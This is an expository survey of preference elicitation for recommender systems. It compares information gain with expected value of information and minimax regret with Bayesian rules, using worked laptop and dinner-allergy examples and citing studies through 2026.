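# Learning preferences and recommending well: when the best question and the best recommendation differ

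## The problem: asking about preferences, then choosing

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person wants in order to choose well for her. Doctors do it before they propose a treatment, and recommender systems ideally do it before they suggest items. Decision theorists study a narrower version, in which an agent, usually a computer program, chooses from a fixed set of items for a user whose preferences it cannot see. The agent may ask her questions before it chooses, but answering them takes time and patience, so it cannot ask about everything.

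The agent aims both to learn about the user and to end with a good choice for her. Learning makes a good choice possible, but a question that serves the first aim may not serve the second. An answer may reveal a good deal about her tastes without changing which item the agent should choose. The items that make a question revealing may also be ones she would be sorry to end up with.

### From long interviews to short ones

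Decision analysts met the problem first. Their trade is to help people reason through hard choices with explicit probabilities and utilities, a utility being a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divided the work into four steps: structure the problem, quantify the uncertainties, quantify the decision maker's preferences, evaluate the alternatives. He thought that quantifying preferences was the weakest link. Part of the remedy was mathematical. If a person's preferences satisfy certain independence conditions, her utility for an outcome with n attributes can take an additive form,

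u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ),

and the analyst needs only n one-attribute curves and n constants. Keeney wanted forms that called for as few questions as possible. One of his own cases was a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to weigh running short against letting blood go out of date. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Decisions with multiple objectives*, a book that first appeared in 1976, gave the approach its standard treatment.

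These interviews were slow. In the classic question, the standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The analyst varies p until the person is indifferent, and that p is the certain outcome's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. In medicine, the lottery may be an imaginary drug that either cures the patient or kills her painlessly. Each outcome needs its own series of questions, and people find them hard.

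Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used a model of prenatal testing with 108 outcomes. Clinicians had often dealt with such complexity by using one utility function for all patients, which led them to advise every woman over 35 to have the test. Yet the best choice in the model depended heavily on how the woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Chajewska and her coauthors therefore treated a new patient's utilities as random variables rather than trying to measure them exactly, and took the starting distribution from other patients. Their program asks the question with the highest value of information, meaning the expected improvement in the decision, and stops once the expected loss from acting on its current advice falls below a threshold.

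They tested this on utilities that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two thresholds, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. With the stricter one, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the loss was 0.001 to 0.015. The longest interview took 16 questions, which is still few for a problem with 108 outcomes. The questions were also fairly easy, because the probability in the first one was typically far (0.41 on average) from the one at which the woman would have been indifferent. However, the sample was small, and the test replayed recorded utilities instead of interviewing new patients, so the results don't include errors from tiredness or confusion.

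Two years later, Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, assigned a penalty to each question, allowed for mistaken answers, and treated the interview as a single planning problem rather than a series of separate choices. He also explained why short interviews can be enough. Some outcomes cannot happen in the case at hand, so their utilities don't affect the decision, and the utilities of others affect it too little to be worth asking about.

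A parallel line of work does not use probabilities. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues start from a utility function known only imprecisely and choose both recommendations and questions by their worst case.

### The loop

Both lines of work share a basic structure, which *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) describes roughly as follows.

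1. Start with a belief about the user's utilities.
2. Ask a question.
3. Observe the answer.
4. Update the belief.
5. If a stopping condition holds, go on; if not, ask again.
6. Recommend the item that is best under the current belief.

The system may have its own rule for when to stop asking, such as a threshold on the remaining uncertainty about the recommendation. The user may also end the questions by choosing an item and leaving.

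Recommenders still run this loop. The one in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) asks the user which of several items she likes most, or whether she would like more or less of some attribute than a given item has. It may stop when no question is expected to improve the recommendation. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the starting belief about a new user comes from patterns in a population, so her answer about one criterion changes the predictions about all the others. *GUIDE* (2026) chooses each question by calculation and uses a language model to word it.

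### Utilities, beliefs and answers

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) lists the parts this kind of problem needs: items, a utility function, a prior belief, possible queries, possible responses and a response model. A small example from Viappiani and Boutilier has all of them and is easy to work by hand.

There are five items. Each has two features, such as a laptop's speed and battery life, and more of either is better.

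| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second feature | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.3 |

**Utility.** The user puts weight w on the first feature and 1 − w on the second, where w lies between 0 and 1. Write u(x; w) for the utility of item x to a user with weight w. Then

u(x; w) = w · (first feature) + (1 − w) · (second feature).

This is Keeney's additive form with two attributes. A user with w = 0.5 gets 0.515 from x1. A user with w = 1 cares only about the first feature, so they get 0.35 from x1.

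**Belief.** The agent knows the items and the formula but not w. Its belief is a probability distribution P(w) over the possible values of w. In the example, the belief starts out uniform between 0 and 1.

Both definitions assume that the user has a settled utility function. Viappiani and Boutilier call this a methodological convenience and grant that people often construct their preferences while deciding. The definitions also assume that utilities can be averaged across the utility functions the user might have, which makes sense only if a utility of 0.5 means the same in each. Boutilier acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that readers troubled by it treat the numbers as money. The five-item example uses a common scale from the start.

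**Query and response model.** A query q is a question put to the user, such as which of two items she prefers. The response model P(r | q, w) is the assumed probability that a user with weight w gives response r. In the noiseless model she always names the item with the higher utility. In the logistic model she makes mistakes, mostly when the items are close: she picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(u(x; w) − u(y; w)))),

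where a larger γ means a more reliable user. When the utilities differ by 1/γ she errs about 27% of the time, and when they differ by 5/γ, less than 1%.

**Bayes' rule.** After a response r the agent replaces P(w) with

P(w | r) = P(r | q, w) · P(w) / P(r),

where P(r) is the probability of that response averaged over the old belief. Values of w that made the answer likely gain weight and the others lose it.

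**Entropy.** The entropy of a belief measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(P) = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w).

For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) applies the same formula, up to the choice of logarithm, to a user's answers to choose which pair of vibration patterns she should compare next. When w is continuous, an integral replaces the sum, and only changes in entropy are meaningful.

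Suppose w can only be 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, so the agent's belief has an entropy of 1 bit. The agent asks whether the user prefers x1 or x2, and her answer follows the logistic model with γ = 10. If w is 0.2, her utilities for x1 and x2 are 0.614 and 0.340, so she says x1 with probability 0.94. If w is 0.8, they are 0.416 and 0.760, so she says x1 with probability 0.03. In this example she says x1, so by Bayes' rule the probability that w is 0.2 rises from 0.5 to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.03), or about 0.97, and the entropy falls to 0.2 bits.

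With the uniform belief and noiseless answers, the same question splits the belief at w = 0.466, where the two items are equally good. An answer of x1 leaves the belief uniform from 0 to 0.466, and an answer of x2 leaves it uniform from 0.466 to 1.

### Which item to recommend

Suppose the agent may ask nothing and has to recommend one item now. The Bayesian rule is to pick the item with the highest expected utility, which is its utility averaged over the belief:

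EU(x; P) = Σ P(w) u(x; w),

again with an integral for continuous w. Because utility in the example is a straight line in w, the average depends only on the mean of w, which is 0.5. The winner is x2, with 0.55.

The other rule looks at regret, the utility that the user loses because she got x when another item would have been best for her:

R(x; w) = max over y of u(y; w) − u(x; w).

At w = 0.9 the best item is x4, worth 0.9, and x1 is worth 0.38, so recommending x1 costs her 0.52. The agent does not know w, but it can work out the largest regret that an item could cause, taken over the set W of all values of w still possible:

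MR(x; W) = max over w in W of R(x; w).

The minimax regret rule picks the item for which this number is smallest. It needs no probabilities, only the set W.

| Item | Utility at w | Best item when w is | Expected utility | Maximum regret | Where the maximum occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.68 − 0.33w | 0.167 to 0.466 | 0.515 | 0.65 | w = 1, against x4 |
| x2 | 0.20 + 0.70w | 0.466 to 0.667 | 0.550 | 0.55 | w = 0, against x3 |
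| x3 | 0.75 − 0.75w | 0 to 0.167 | 0.375 | 1.00 | w = 1, against x4 |
| x4 | w | 0.667 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.75 | w = 0, against x3 |
| x5 | 0.30 + 0.20w | never | 0.400 | 0.50 | w = 1, against x4 |

The minimax choice is x5, with a maximum regret of 0.5, even though x5 is not the best item for any user. For every w, some other item beats it by at least 0.13. The Bayesian rule would not choose x5 under any belief, because expected utility depends only on the mean of w, and x5 loses at every possible mean. It has the smallest maximum regret because it is mediocre for everyone, while each of the other items is a bad choice for some user. For example, x2 gives 0.2 to a user with w = 0, who could have had 0.75 from x3.

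Choosing the more cautious x5 over x2 reduces the worst case by 0.05 but lowers expected utility by 0.15. That is a poor trade if the uniform belief has any solid basis. If the belief only stands in for ignorance, the 0.15 means little and the worst-case guarantee is more reliable. Viappiani and Boutilier do not argue for either rule. They note that the Bayesian rule handles mistaken answers and can use what is known about other people, but that a prior may be hard to obtain or unavailable.

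Some of this dispute goes away if the agent can ask the user a question. Suppose it asks whether she prefers x1 or x2, and her answer is noiseless. If she says x1, w is at most 0.466, and x1 has both the highest expected utility (0.603) and the smallest maximum regret (0.07). If she says x2, both rules recommend x4, which has an expected utility of 0.733 and a maximum regret of 0.06. After either answer, the two rules agree, and neither recommends x5.

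An agent that knew w exactly would always recommend the best item, and would average 0.684 over the uniform belief. Recommending x2 without asking anything averages 0.55. Asking questions can therefore add at most 0.134 on average, however many the agent asks.

### Three ways of scoring the agent

When the user answers "x2", she is saying that she prefers x2 to x1, and the agent responds by recommending x4, which she was not shown. The arithmetic is correct, since her answer leaves w anywhere from 0.466 to 1 and x4 is the better item over most of that range. But how well the agent has served her depends on whether she only answered a question or took x2 and went home.

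One way to score the agent is by its final recommendation alone. The items in the questions then have no downside except the effort of answering. Prenatal testing is an example, since answering a question about miscarriage does not cause one. The goal is to minimize final regret, the regret of the last recommendation. Researchers who study bandits (problems in which an agent learns by repeatedly choosing among options with unknown rewards) call this simple regret. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) notes that an algorithm with this goal may explore freely, and that some researchers therefore use the term pure exploration.

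In other settings, such as shopping sites, the user may take an item from any shortlist, a small set of items shown together. The products on the screen serve both as a question about her taste and as items she can buy. Viappiani and Boutilier stress that she can end the interaction at any moment, so each shortlist should contain something she would be glad to have. The score is the utility of the item she takes.

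In other cases, every item shown counts. A listener hears each song a music service tries out on her, including the ones it plays mainly to see how she reacts. The goal is then to minimize cumulative regret, the sum of the regrets of everything shown or chosen along the way.

The table below shows how much this matters for the five items. It scores three opening moves, assuming noiseless answers and the uniform belief. The score in the last column is the average expected utility of the items on display.

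| Items shown | Only the final recommendation counts | The user takes her pick | Every item shown counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.672 | 0.662 | 0.533 |
| x3 and x5 | 0.673 | 0.507 | 0.388 |
| x2 alone | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

If only the final recommendation counts, asking about x3 and x5 is very slightly better than asking about x1 and x2. Items x3 and x5 have the lowest expected utility, and the agent will recommend neither afterwards. The question helps because the user's choice splits the range of w at a useful point (0.474), after which the agent recommends x1 or x4. If the user gets the item she chooses, offering x3 and x5 is worse than giving her x2 without asking anything. If every item shown counts, showing x2 alone is best, although the agent learns nothing from it.

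So whether learning and recommending conflict depends on the scoring. When only the final recommendation counts, the agent can ask a good question that includes a poor item without harming the user. When she may take an item from any shortlist, Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, with noiseless answers, the best shortlist of a given size is also a best single question of that size, even though the pair x3 and x5 seems to suggest a conflict. When every item counts, learning and recommending do conflict, but the last column overstates how much because it covers only one round. An agent with many rounds ahead can make up for an early loss through better choices later.

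Studies of bandits find the same divide. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) finds that when some low-reward actions are highly informative, methods built to keep cumulative regret low fail to exploit them, which hurts the final recommendation. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) describes a planning algorithm, RHO, that can put more weight on simple regret or on cumulative regret. With all the weight on cumulative regret, RHO becomes a greedy rule that always takes the action that looks best at the moment. Some researchers now report both kinds of regret. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) gives each new user ten interactions and records both the regret at the tenth and the total over all ten, because a recommender can make a good final suggestion after nine bad ones.

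## Choosing a question: uncertainty removed or decision improved

When only the final recommendation counts, the agent can judge a question by the expected benefit of its answer, which researchers mostly measure in one of two ways. Information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the user. Expected value of information (EVOI) is the expected increase in the utility of the item the agent will recommend. Both measures often lead to the same choice of question. When they don't, an agent that follows information gain can use its only question to learn something that hardly matters to the recommendation.

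### The two criteria

Write P for the current belief and P_r for the belief after response r. The information gain of a query q is

IG(q) = H(P) − Σ P(r) H(P_r),

where the sum runs over the possible responses. An equivalent formula starts from the answer instead of the user:

IG(q) = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w).

The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict now. The second measures how hard it would still be to predict for someone who knew the user's tastes exactly.

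Some systems leave out the second term, which can lead them to choose irrelevant questions. *BED-LLM* (2025), which chooses questions for a language model to ask, gives the example of a system that is trying to learn someone's taste in films and considers asking about ice cream. People's answers would vary a lot, so the first term is large. But knowing a person's taste in films does not help to predict their favourite ice cream, so the second term is just as large and the information gain is zero. When answers are noiseless, the second term is zero and the information gain equals the entropy of the answer.

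EVOI needs two more definitions. Let EU*(P) be the expected utility of the best item under belief P. The expected posterior utility (EPU) of a query is the expected utility of the best recommendation once the agent knows the answer:

EPU(q) = Σ P(r) EU*(P_r).

EVOI is the improvement over recommending now:

EVOI(q) = EPU(q) − EU*(P).

Information gain is measured in bits and EVOI in units of utility. An agent can therefore subtract the cost of asking directly from EVOI, but needs an exchange rate to subtract it from information gain. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for optimising several objectives at once, avoids the need for an exchange rate by comparing ratios. It chooses between two types of question, one of which costs 15% more, and asks the more expensive type only if it expects at least 15% more information from it.

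### Computing them from samples

Summing exactly over all possible users is rarely feasible, so programs draw m samples w₁, …, w_m from the belief. For each sample wⱼ and each response r, they first compute P(r | q, wⱼ) from the response model.

To get the information gain:

1. Average P(r | q, wⱼ) over the samples, which gives P(r).
2. Compute the entropy of P(r).
3. Compute the entropy of the answer for each sample separately, average these, and subtract the average from the result of step 2.

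To get EVOI:

1. For each response r and each item x, average P(r | q, wⱼ) · u(x; wⱼ) over the samples.
2. For each response, keep the item with the largest average, and add these maxima up. The total is the EPU.
3. Subtract the highest average utility that any single item has without the question.

*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies an equivalent of the first calculation to weighted samples to decide which pair of variables to ask an expert about next. QUIVER instead simulates answers, reweights the samples after each one, and averages the drop in entropy.

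Information gain and EVOI can both be calculated by hand for the earlier example in which w is either 0.2 or 0.8. The two answers to the question about x1 and x2 are about equally likely, so the entropy of the answer is almost exactly 1 bit. Knowing w would reduce that entropy to 0.27 bits on average, so the information gain is 0.73 bits. After the answer "x1", the best recommendation is x1, which contributes 0.2948 to the EPU. After "x2", the best recommendation is x4, which contributes 0.3936. The EPU is therefore about 0.688. Without the question, the agent would recommend x2, which has an expected utility of 0.55, so the EVOI is 0.138.

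The EVOI calculation has to go through every item in the catalogue, while the information-gain calculation needs only the items in the question. This is a strong practical reason to prefer information gain when the catalogue has a million items, though it makes no difference with five.

### A dinner guest with a possible allergy

Suppose an agent is ordering dinner for a guest and must choose Thai or Italian food, with or without nuts. Dinner is worth 0.9, plus 0.1 if she prefers that cuisine. A nut-free dish is worth 0.2 less than the same dish with nuts. If she is allergic and the dish contains nuts, the loss is 10. She is equally likely to prefer either cuisine, and she has a nut allergy with probability 0.1, independent of her cuisine preference.

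If the agent asks nothing, a dish with nuts has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.1 · 10 = −0.05, and a nut-free dish has 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. So the agent would order a nut-free dish of either cuisine. It now gets to ask one question.

| Question | Information gain | What the agent orders afterwards | EPU | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cuisine do you prefer? | 1.00 bit | Nut-free, in her cuisine | 0.80 | 0.05 |
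| Are you allergic to nuts? | 0.47 bits | With nuts if she says no, nut-free if she says yes | 0.93 | 0.18 |

The cuisine question scores about twice as high as the allergy question on information gain, but the allergy question scores more than three times as high on EVOI. The allergy question yields fewer bits because the answer is "no" nine times out of ten, so the agent can already guess it.

The allergy question's EVOI of 0.18 comes from the 90% of guests who are not allergic and can now have a dish worth 0.2 more. Preventing allergic reactions adds nothing to this value, because the agent already orders nut-free food by default. The EVOI would therefore still be 0.18 if the loss from a reaction were 1,000 instead of 10. If the loss were below 2, the agent would order nuts by default, and the question would be worth 0.1 · (loss − 0.2). The cuisine question is better when the loss is below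 0.7, and the allergy question is worthless when the loss is 0.2 or less. The allergy question's information gain is 0.47 bits in every case, because it does not depend on the utilities.

If the guest is willing to answer both questions, the agent ends up with 0.98 whichever it asks first. The choice of criterion matters when the agent can ask a limited number of questions.

*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives a similar example from recruiting. A recruiter could ask a candidate whether she would relocate or whether she prefers coffee to tea. Either answer may give one bit of information, but only the answer about relocating is likely to matter for the job.

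### When the criteria agree

In the five-item example with the uniform belief and noiseless answers, asking the user to compare x1 with x4 gives almost exactly 1 bit of information and an EVOI of 0.124. Comparing x1 with x3 gives 0.65 bits and an EVOI of 0.072. The first question scores higher on both criteria, which give the same ranking of all ten possible pairs.

They agree because every question here does the same thing: it cuts the range of w at some point s, and the answer places the user on one side of the cut. The information gain is the entropy of a split with probabilities s and 1 − s, which is highest at s = 0.5. For any s between 0.333 and 0.932, the agent will recommend x1 after one answer and x4 after the other, and the EVOI works out as

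0.68s − 0.665s² − 0.05.

This is highest at s = 0.511, exactly where comparing x1 with x4 makes the split. The two peaks are so close that an even split would reduce utility by less than 0.0001.

The agreement breaks down once the agent knows enough to choose. Suppose the user has said that she prefers x4 to x2, so that w is at least 0.667. Item x4 is now the best one whatever w is. Asking her to compare x1 with x5 would still yield 0.61 bits about w, but the EVOI is zero. Methods that target decision regions, the sets of w for which the same item is best, are built to skip such questions. (An EVOI of zero does not always make a question useless, because two answers together can sometimes change a recommendation that neither would change alone.)

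*UpliftMem* (2026), which is about choosing what an AI agent should retrieve from its memory, identifies two things that EVOI takes into account and information gain does not. One is the margin, meaning how far ahead the leading option already is. The other is the scale of the utilities. Suppose the agent is choosing between two options, and its belief about the difference in their utilities is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An answer will cut the variance from σ² to σ² − s². Then

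IG = ½ log₂(σ² / (σ² − s²)),

EVOI = s · φ(μ/s) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/s),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Both quantities rise with s. If every available question is about this one comparison, the two criteria therefore rank the questions identically, as UpliftMem points out.

Information gain and EVOI can disagree widely across different comparisons. With σ = 1, a question that halves the variance gains half a bit. Its EVOI is 0.28 if the two options are level (μ = 0), but only 0.025 if one leads by 1, because the answer will rarely overturn the lead. Multiplying all the utilities by ten multiplies the EVOI by ten and leaves the bits unchanged. A question that reveals the difference exactly has infinite information gain but finite EVOI.

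One question is at least as good as another for every decision if someone who had the answer to the first could reproduce the answer to the second by adding random errors. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains this result, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. For example, asking the guest about her allergy is at least as good as asking a friend of hers who sometimes misremembers it, whether judged by information gain, EVOI or any other measure of the same kind. The cuisine and allergy questions are not related in this way, so the choice between them depends on the criterion.

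### Measuring uncertainty by the decision

The statistician Morris DeGroot showed in 1962 that the uncertainty criterion and the utility criterion both measure uncertainty, but in different ways. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) describes how Dennis Lindley used Shannon's mutual information in 1956 to measure how informative an experiment is, and how DeGroot then extended entropy and mutual information to arbitrary loss functions.

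For a recommender, the natural measure is the utility it expects to lose through not knowing the user:

D(P) = Σ P(w) · max over x of u(x; w) − EU*(P).

The first term is what an agent would get on average if it knew w, and the second is what this agent gets on average from its best recommendation. D(P) is therefore the expected regret of recommending now. It is zero when the agent knows w, and also when one item is best for every user the agent still considers possible.

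The expected fall in D after a question is

D(P) − Σ P(r) D(P_r).

This equals EVOI because the average of the updated beliefs over the possible answers is the old belief. The first term of D therefore has the same average before and after the question, and it cancels. This leaves Σ P(r) EU*(P_r) − EU*(P), which is the definition of EVOI. EVOI is never negative, because an agent could ignore the answer and do as well as before.

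In the five-item example, D starts at 0.134, which is the most that questions could add. Comparing x1 with x4 brings it down to about 0.011 on average. That question removes 92% of the uncertainty that matters for the recommendation, although w could still be anywhere in a range about half as wide as before. For the dinner guest, D starts at 0.23. The cuisine question leaves 0.18 and the allergy question leaves 0.05.

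Conversely, any measure of uncertainty that is concave (so that on average it cannot rise when an answer comes in) and is zero under certainty is the D of some decision problem, a result by Frankel and Kamenica presented in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022). For entropy, the problem is forecasting. The agent announces a probability distribution Q over w and incurs a loss of −log₂ Q(w) once the true w is revealed. It minimizes its expected loss by announcing its actual belief P, and that loss is then H(P), so for this agent information gain is EVOI. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives information gain from the same logarithmic score. If the agent instead had to name a single number and its loss were the squared error, the measure would be the variance, as *On the Structure of Information* (2024) notes.

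An agent that maximises information gain is trying to describe the user accurately, so every detail of w counts, even though a recommender only has to pick an item. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) argues more generally that choosing an uncertainty measure implicitly chooses a set of decision problems, and assumes that whoever acts on the results will act optimally for one of them.

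All of this concerns averages over answers. A particular answer can leave the agent expecting less than before, as DeGroot discussed in a later paper, *Changes in Utility as Information*. Suppose that only 1% of guests are allergic. The agent would then order nuts by default and expect 0.85. If it asks and the guest says yes, it switches to a nut-free dish and expects 0.75, which is 0.10 less. Yet this answer is what makes asking worthwhile, because the default order would have left this guest with −9.05.

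### Greedy entropy reduction

Information gain has a mathematical guarantee that EVOI lacks. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) proved that, under certain conditions, maximising information gain one question at a time, a policy they call entropy pursuit, does as well over a whole interview as any plan could.

In the model, the user has a weight for each feature, the agent shows her m items, and she names her favourite, sometimes wrongly. The key assumption is that her errors depend only on which item she really prefers, not on how strongly she prefers it. Her answer then gives information about her weights only by giving information about her true favourite. So the information gain depends only on the error rates and the probability the agent currently assigns to each item being her favourite.

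Because the error rates stay the same, no question can yield more than a fixed amount of information C, whatever the user has said before. The total information from K questions is the sum of the expected gains at each step, so it cannot exceed K · C. No plan can therefore yield more information than one that gets C from every question.

Suppose the agent shows two items, and the user answers at random 30% of the time and truthfully otherwise. She is then right 85% of the time, so C is 0.39 bits. The agent gains this much from a question when it thinks each item is equally likely to be her favourite. Ten such questions remove at most 3.9 bits of uncertainty.

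The theorem requires that a question with the maximum gain always be available. Pallone and colleagues prove that one is when the errors are symmetric, as in this example, and the agent can invent items with any features. A finite catalogue may not offer such a question, although in their simulations the agent came reasonably close to the maximum gain. The proof also doesn't cover the logistic model, which violates the assumption about errors.

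Pallone and colleagues also asked how lower entropy translates into something more practical. After the interview, the agent faces a test question with n randomly chosen items and has to predict which one the user would choose. The misclassification error is the probability that it gets this wrong, and it satisfies

error ≥ (H − I − 1) / log₂ n,

where H is the average entropy of the right answer before the interview and I is the number of bits that the agent has learned about the user. If there are eight equally likely answers, H is 3, and an agent that has learned nothing must be wrong at least two thirds of the time. Learning is thus necessary for predicting well. The bound does not show that it is sufficient, and it drops to zero after 2 bits, or about five questions at 0.39 bits each. For n = 2 it is never above zero, so it says nothing about pairwise tests.

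All the simulations used pairwise tests, with simulated users and 13,108 physics papers from 2014 as the items. They compared entropy pursuit with the knowledge gradient, which chooses the question that will most reduce the misclassification error if the interview ends right after it. Each policy did slightly better on its own measure. Entropy pursuit needed far less computation, because the knowledge gradient has to check every candidate question against every possible test question. With the computation the knowledge gradient needs to consider 15 items, entropy pursuit could consider 149.

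This is good evidence that entropy is an adequate proxy for accuracy in predicting a user's choices. It is weaker evidence that entropy suits an agent judged by the final regret of its recommendation. Misclassification error ignores how much utility is at stake, and it counts a wrong prediction about two items the agent would never recommend as heavily as one about the two front-runners.

Pallone and colleagues advise against using entropy to decide how many items to show. In their model, showing more items always yields more information, so entropy pursuit would choose the longest list allowed. But in the simulations, comparisons of two items reduced the misclassification error faster than comparisons of three when answers were noisy or the agent already knew a lot. Real users may also become less reliable as lists grow, which the model leaves out.

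### Making EVOI affordable

Two later studies have weakened the case for information gain, which rests partly on computing time. Vendrov and colleagues explain that scoring one question with k items takes time proportional to N · m · k², where N is the size of the catalogue and m is the number of samples. A catalogue of 1,682 films has about 1.4 million pairs to score, and finding the best one by exhaustive search took over a day.

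The solution is to search over imaginary items instead of actual ones. Each item is a point in a space of features, so the program can start with imaginary items anywhere in that space and adjust them by gradient ascent, moving them step by step in the direction that raises EVOI fastest. When it can't improve them further, it works out which real item it would recommend after each answer and puts those items in the question. ContFree, the fastest version, treats the items in the question as the recommendations throughout the search. ContAlter, which is slower but more accurate, alternates between adjusting the question and looking up the best real recommendations.

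The table gives the average time in seconds to produce one question. The greedy method, for comparison, builds the question one item at a time.

| Catalogue | Samples | Items per question | Greedy | ContAlter | ContFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,682 films | 943 | 2 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 books | 100 | 2 | 0.77 | 2.54 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 books | 500 | 2 | 4.26 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 books | 500 | 5 | 17.62 | 3.14 | 1.00 |

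The gradient methods are slower on the small catalogue, but their running times barely grow with problem size. In a synthetic test of question quality, ContAlter's first question had an EVOI of 3.27, compared with 3.36 for the best possible question. ContAlter reduced regret from 10.45 to 1.0 in five questions, while the greedy method and two other fast heuristics needed seven.

With the films, however, a very simple rule worked best. It draws two possible users from the belief and asks about the favourite film of each. The rule cut regret to a tenth of its starting value in five questions, while ContAlter, the greedy method and even the exhaustive search took six. The last small gain in one-step EVOI does not seem to matter much.

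The book experiments hint at the difference between the two criteria. When Vendrov and colleagues started the gradient search from questions that split the sampled users evenly, which are close to the questions that maximise information gain, the results were mediocre. The method became competitive again when they started from sampled users' favourite books. They suspect that the even splits missed important structure in the catalogue.

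*Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) drops the explicit belief. A company that already runs a recommender has records of what the system asked in past sessions, what the user answered, and how satisfied she was with the final recommendation. Martin and colleagues trained a neural network on such records to predict, from the conversation so far, the user's next answer and the utility of the eventual recommendation. These predictions are enough to compute EVOI. For each possible answer, the program adds the answer to the conversation, predicts the resulting utility, and weights it by the probability of the answer. The method requires neither Bayes' rule nor the assumption that utility is linear.

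They tested this on two sets of film ratings and one of music reviews from Amazon, with yes-or-no questions such as whether the user likes science fiction. The model-free versions generally recommended as well as or better than the Bayesian versions, in less time. But the users and the training sessions were simulated, and the questions in those sessions were chosen at random, so the training data covered all the questions. Records from a real system would cover only the questions it tends to ask. The model-free approach also has no explicit belief about the user's utilities from which to compute entropy, so EVOI is easier to compute here than an entropy criterion.

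### Comparisons from 2026

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on an assistant built from a language model. The model estimated its own belief about what the user wanted, simulated the user's answers, and asked a question only if the question's EVOI exceeded a fixed penalty for asking. The researchers compared this with asking a set number of questions and with asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Like an entropy criterion, a confidence threshold does not account for the stakes.

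One task mixed two guessing games, in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the EVOI rule scored 5.01, while the best alternative, tuned for that penalty, scored 3.65. In an example with the same penalty, the EVOI rule continued the questions about the disease for several rounds after the confidence rule would have stopped. Across all tasks and penalties, the EVOI rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

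When each question carried a high penalty of 0.20, the EVOI agent scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate beliefs and utilities, this should not happen on average, because the agent asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

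The quality of the belief may matter more than the criterion in other settings too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* tested four ways of choosing questions, but not EVOI. Two were based on information gain and two only on how unpredictable the answer was. Their results differed by at most 0.04 on a five-point scale, and no method was best on all four datasets.

EVOI also falls short when an agent will serve the same person again, because EVOI computed for the current task alone gives no value to questions that matter only for later tasks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies this problem in web assistants that carry out a series of tasks for one user. The paper's method still values questions by how much they improve decisions, but it also counts the expected use of the answers in later tasks. It achieved 84.2% of the benefit of asking everything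 with 27.6% of the questions, and it did better than current-task EVOI over a range of question budgets.

Lindley proposed information gain for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world" (quoted in *Active Inference with People*, 2026). De Lima and Yang argue that journalism and oral history need a different measure, because the interviewer has no decision to improve and information gain ignores that some facts are worth far more than others. One option is to let a language model judge which information is worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang had 11 models make 10,082 such judgments each, and most of the correlations between pairs of models were only 0.2 to 0.6. Without a stated decision, the agent's questions therefore depend heavily on which model does the judging.

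## Learning only what the decision depends on

The agent can stop asking once its belief lies inside a single decision region, where the same item is best for every w it still considers possible. Several methods choose questions that get the belief there quickly, and ignore any uncertainty that remains inside the region. This reduces the number of questions when the agent knows which decision it will face. If the decision changes later, the uncertainty it ignored may matter.

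### Decision regions

In the five-item example, each decision region is an interval of w:

```
0       0.167             0.466       0.667                 1
|   x3    |       x1        |    x2     |        x4         |
```

Item x5 has no region because it is never the best.

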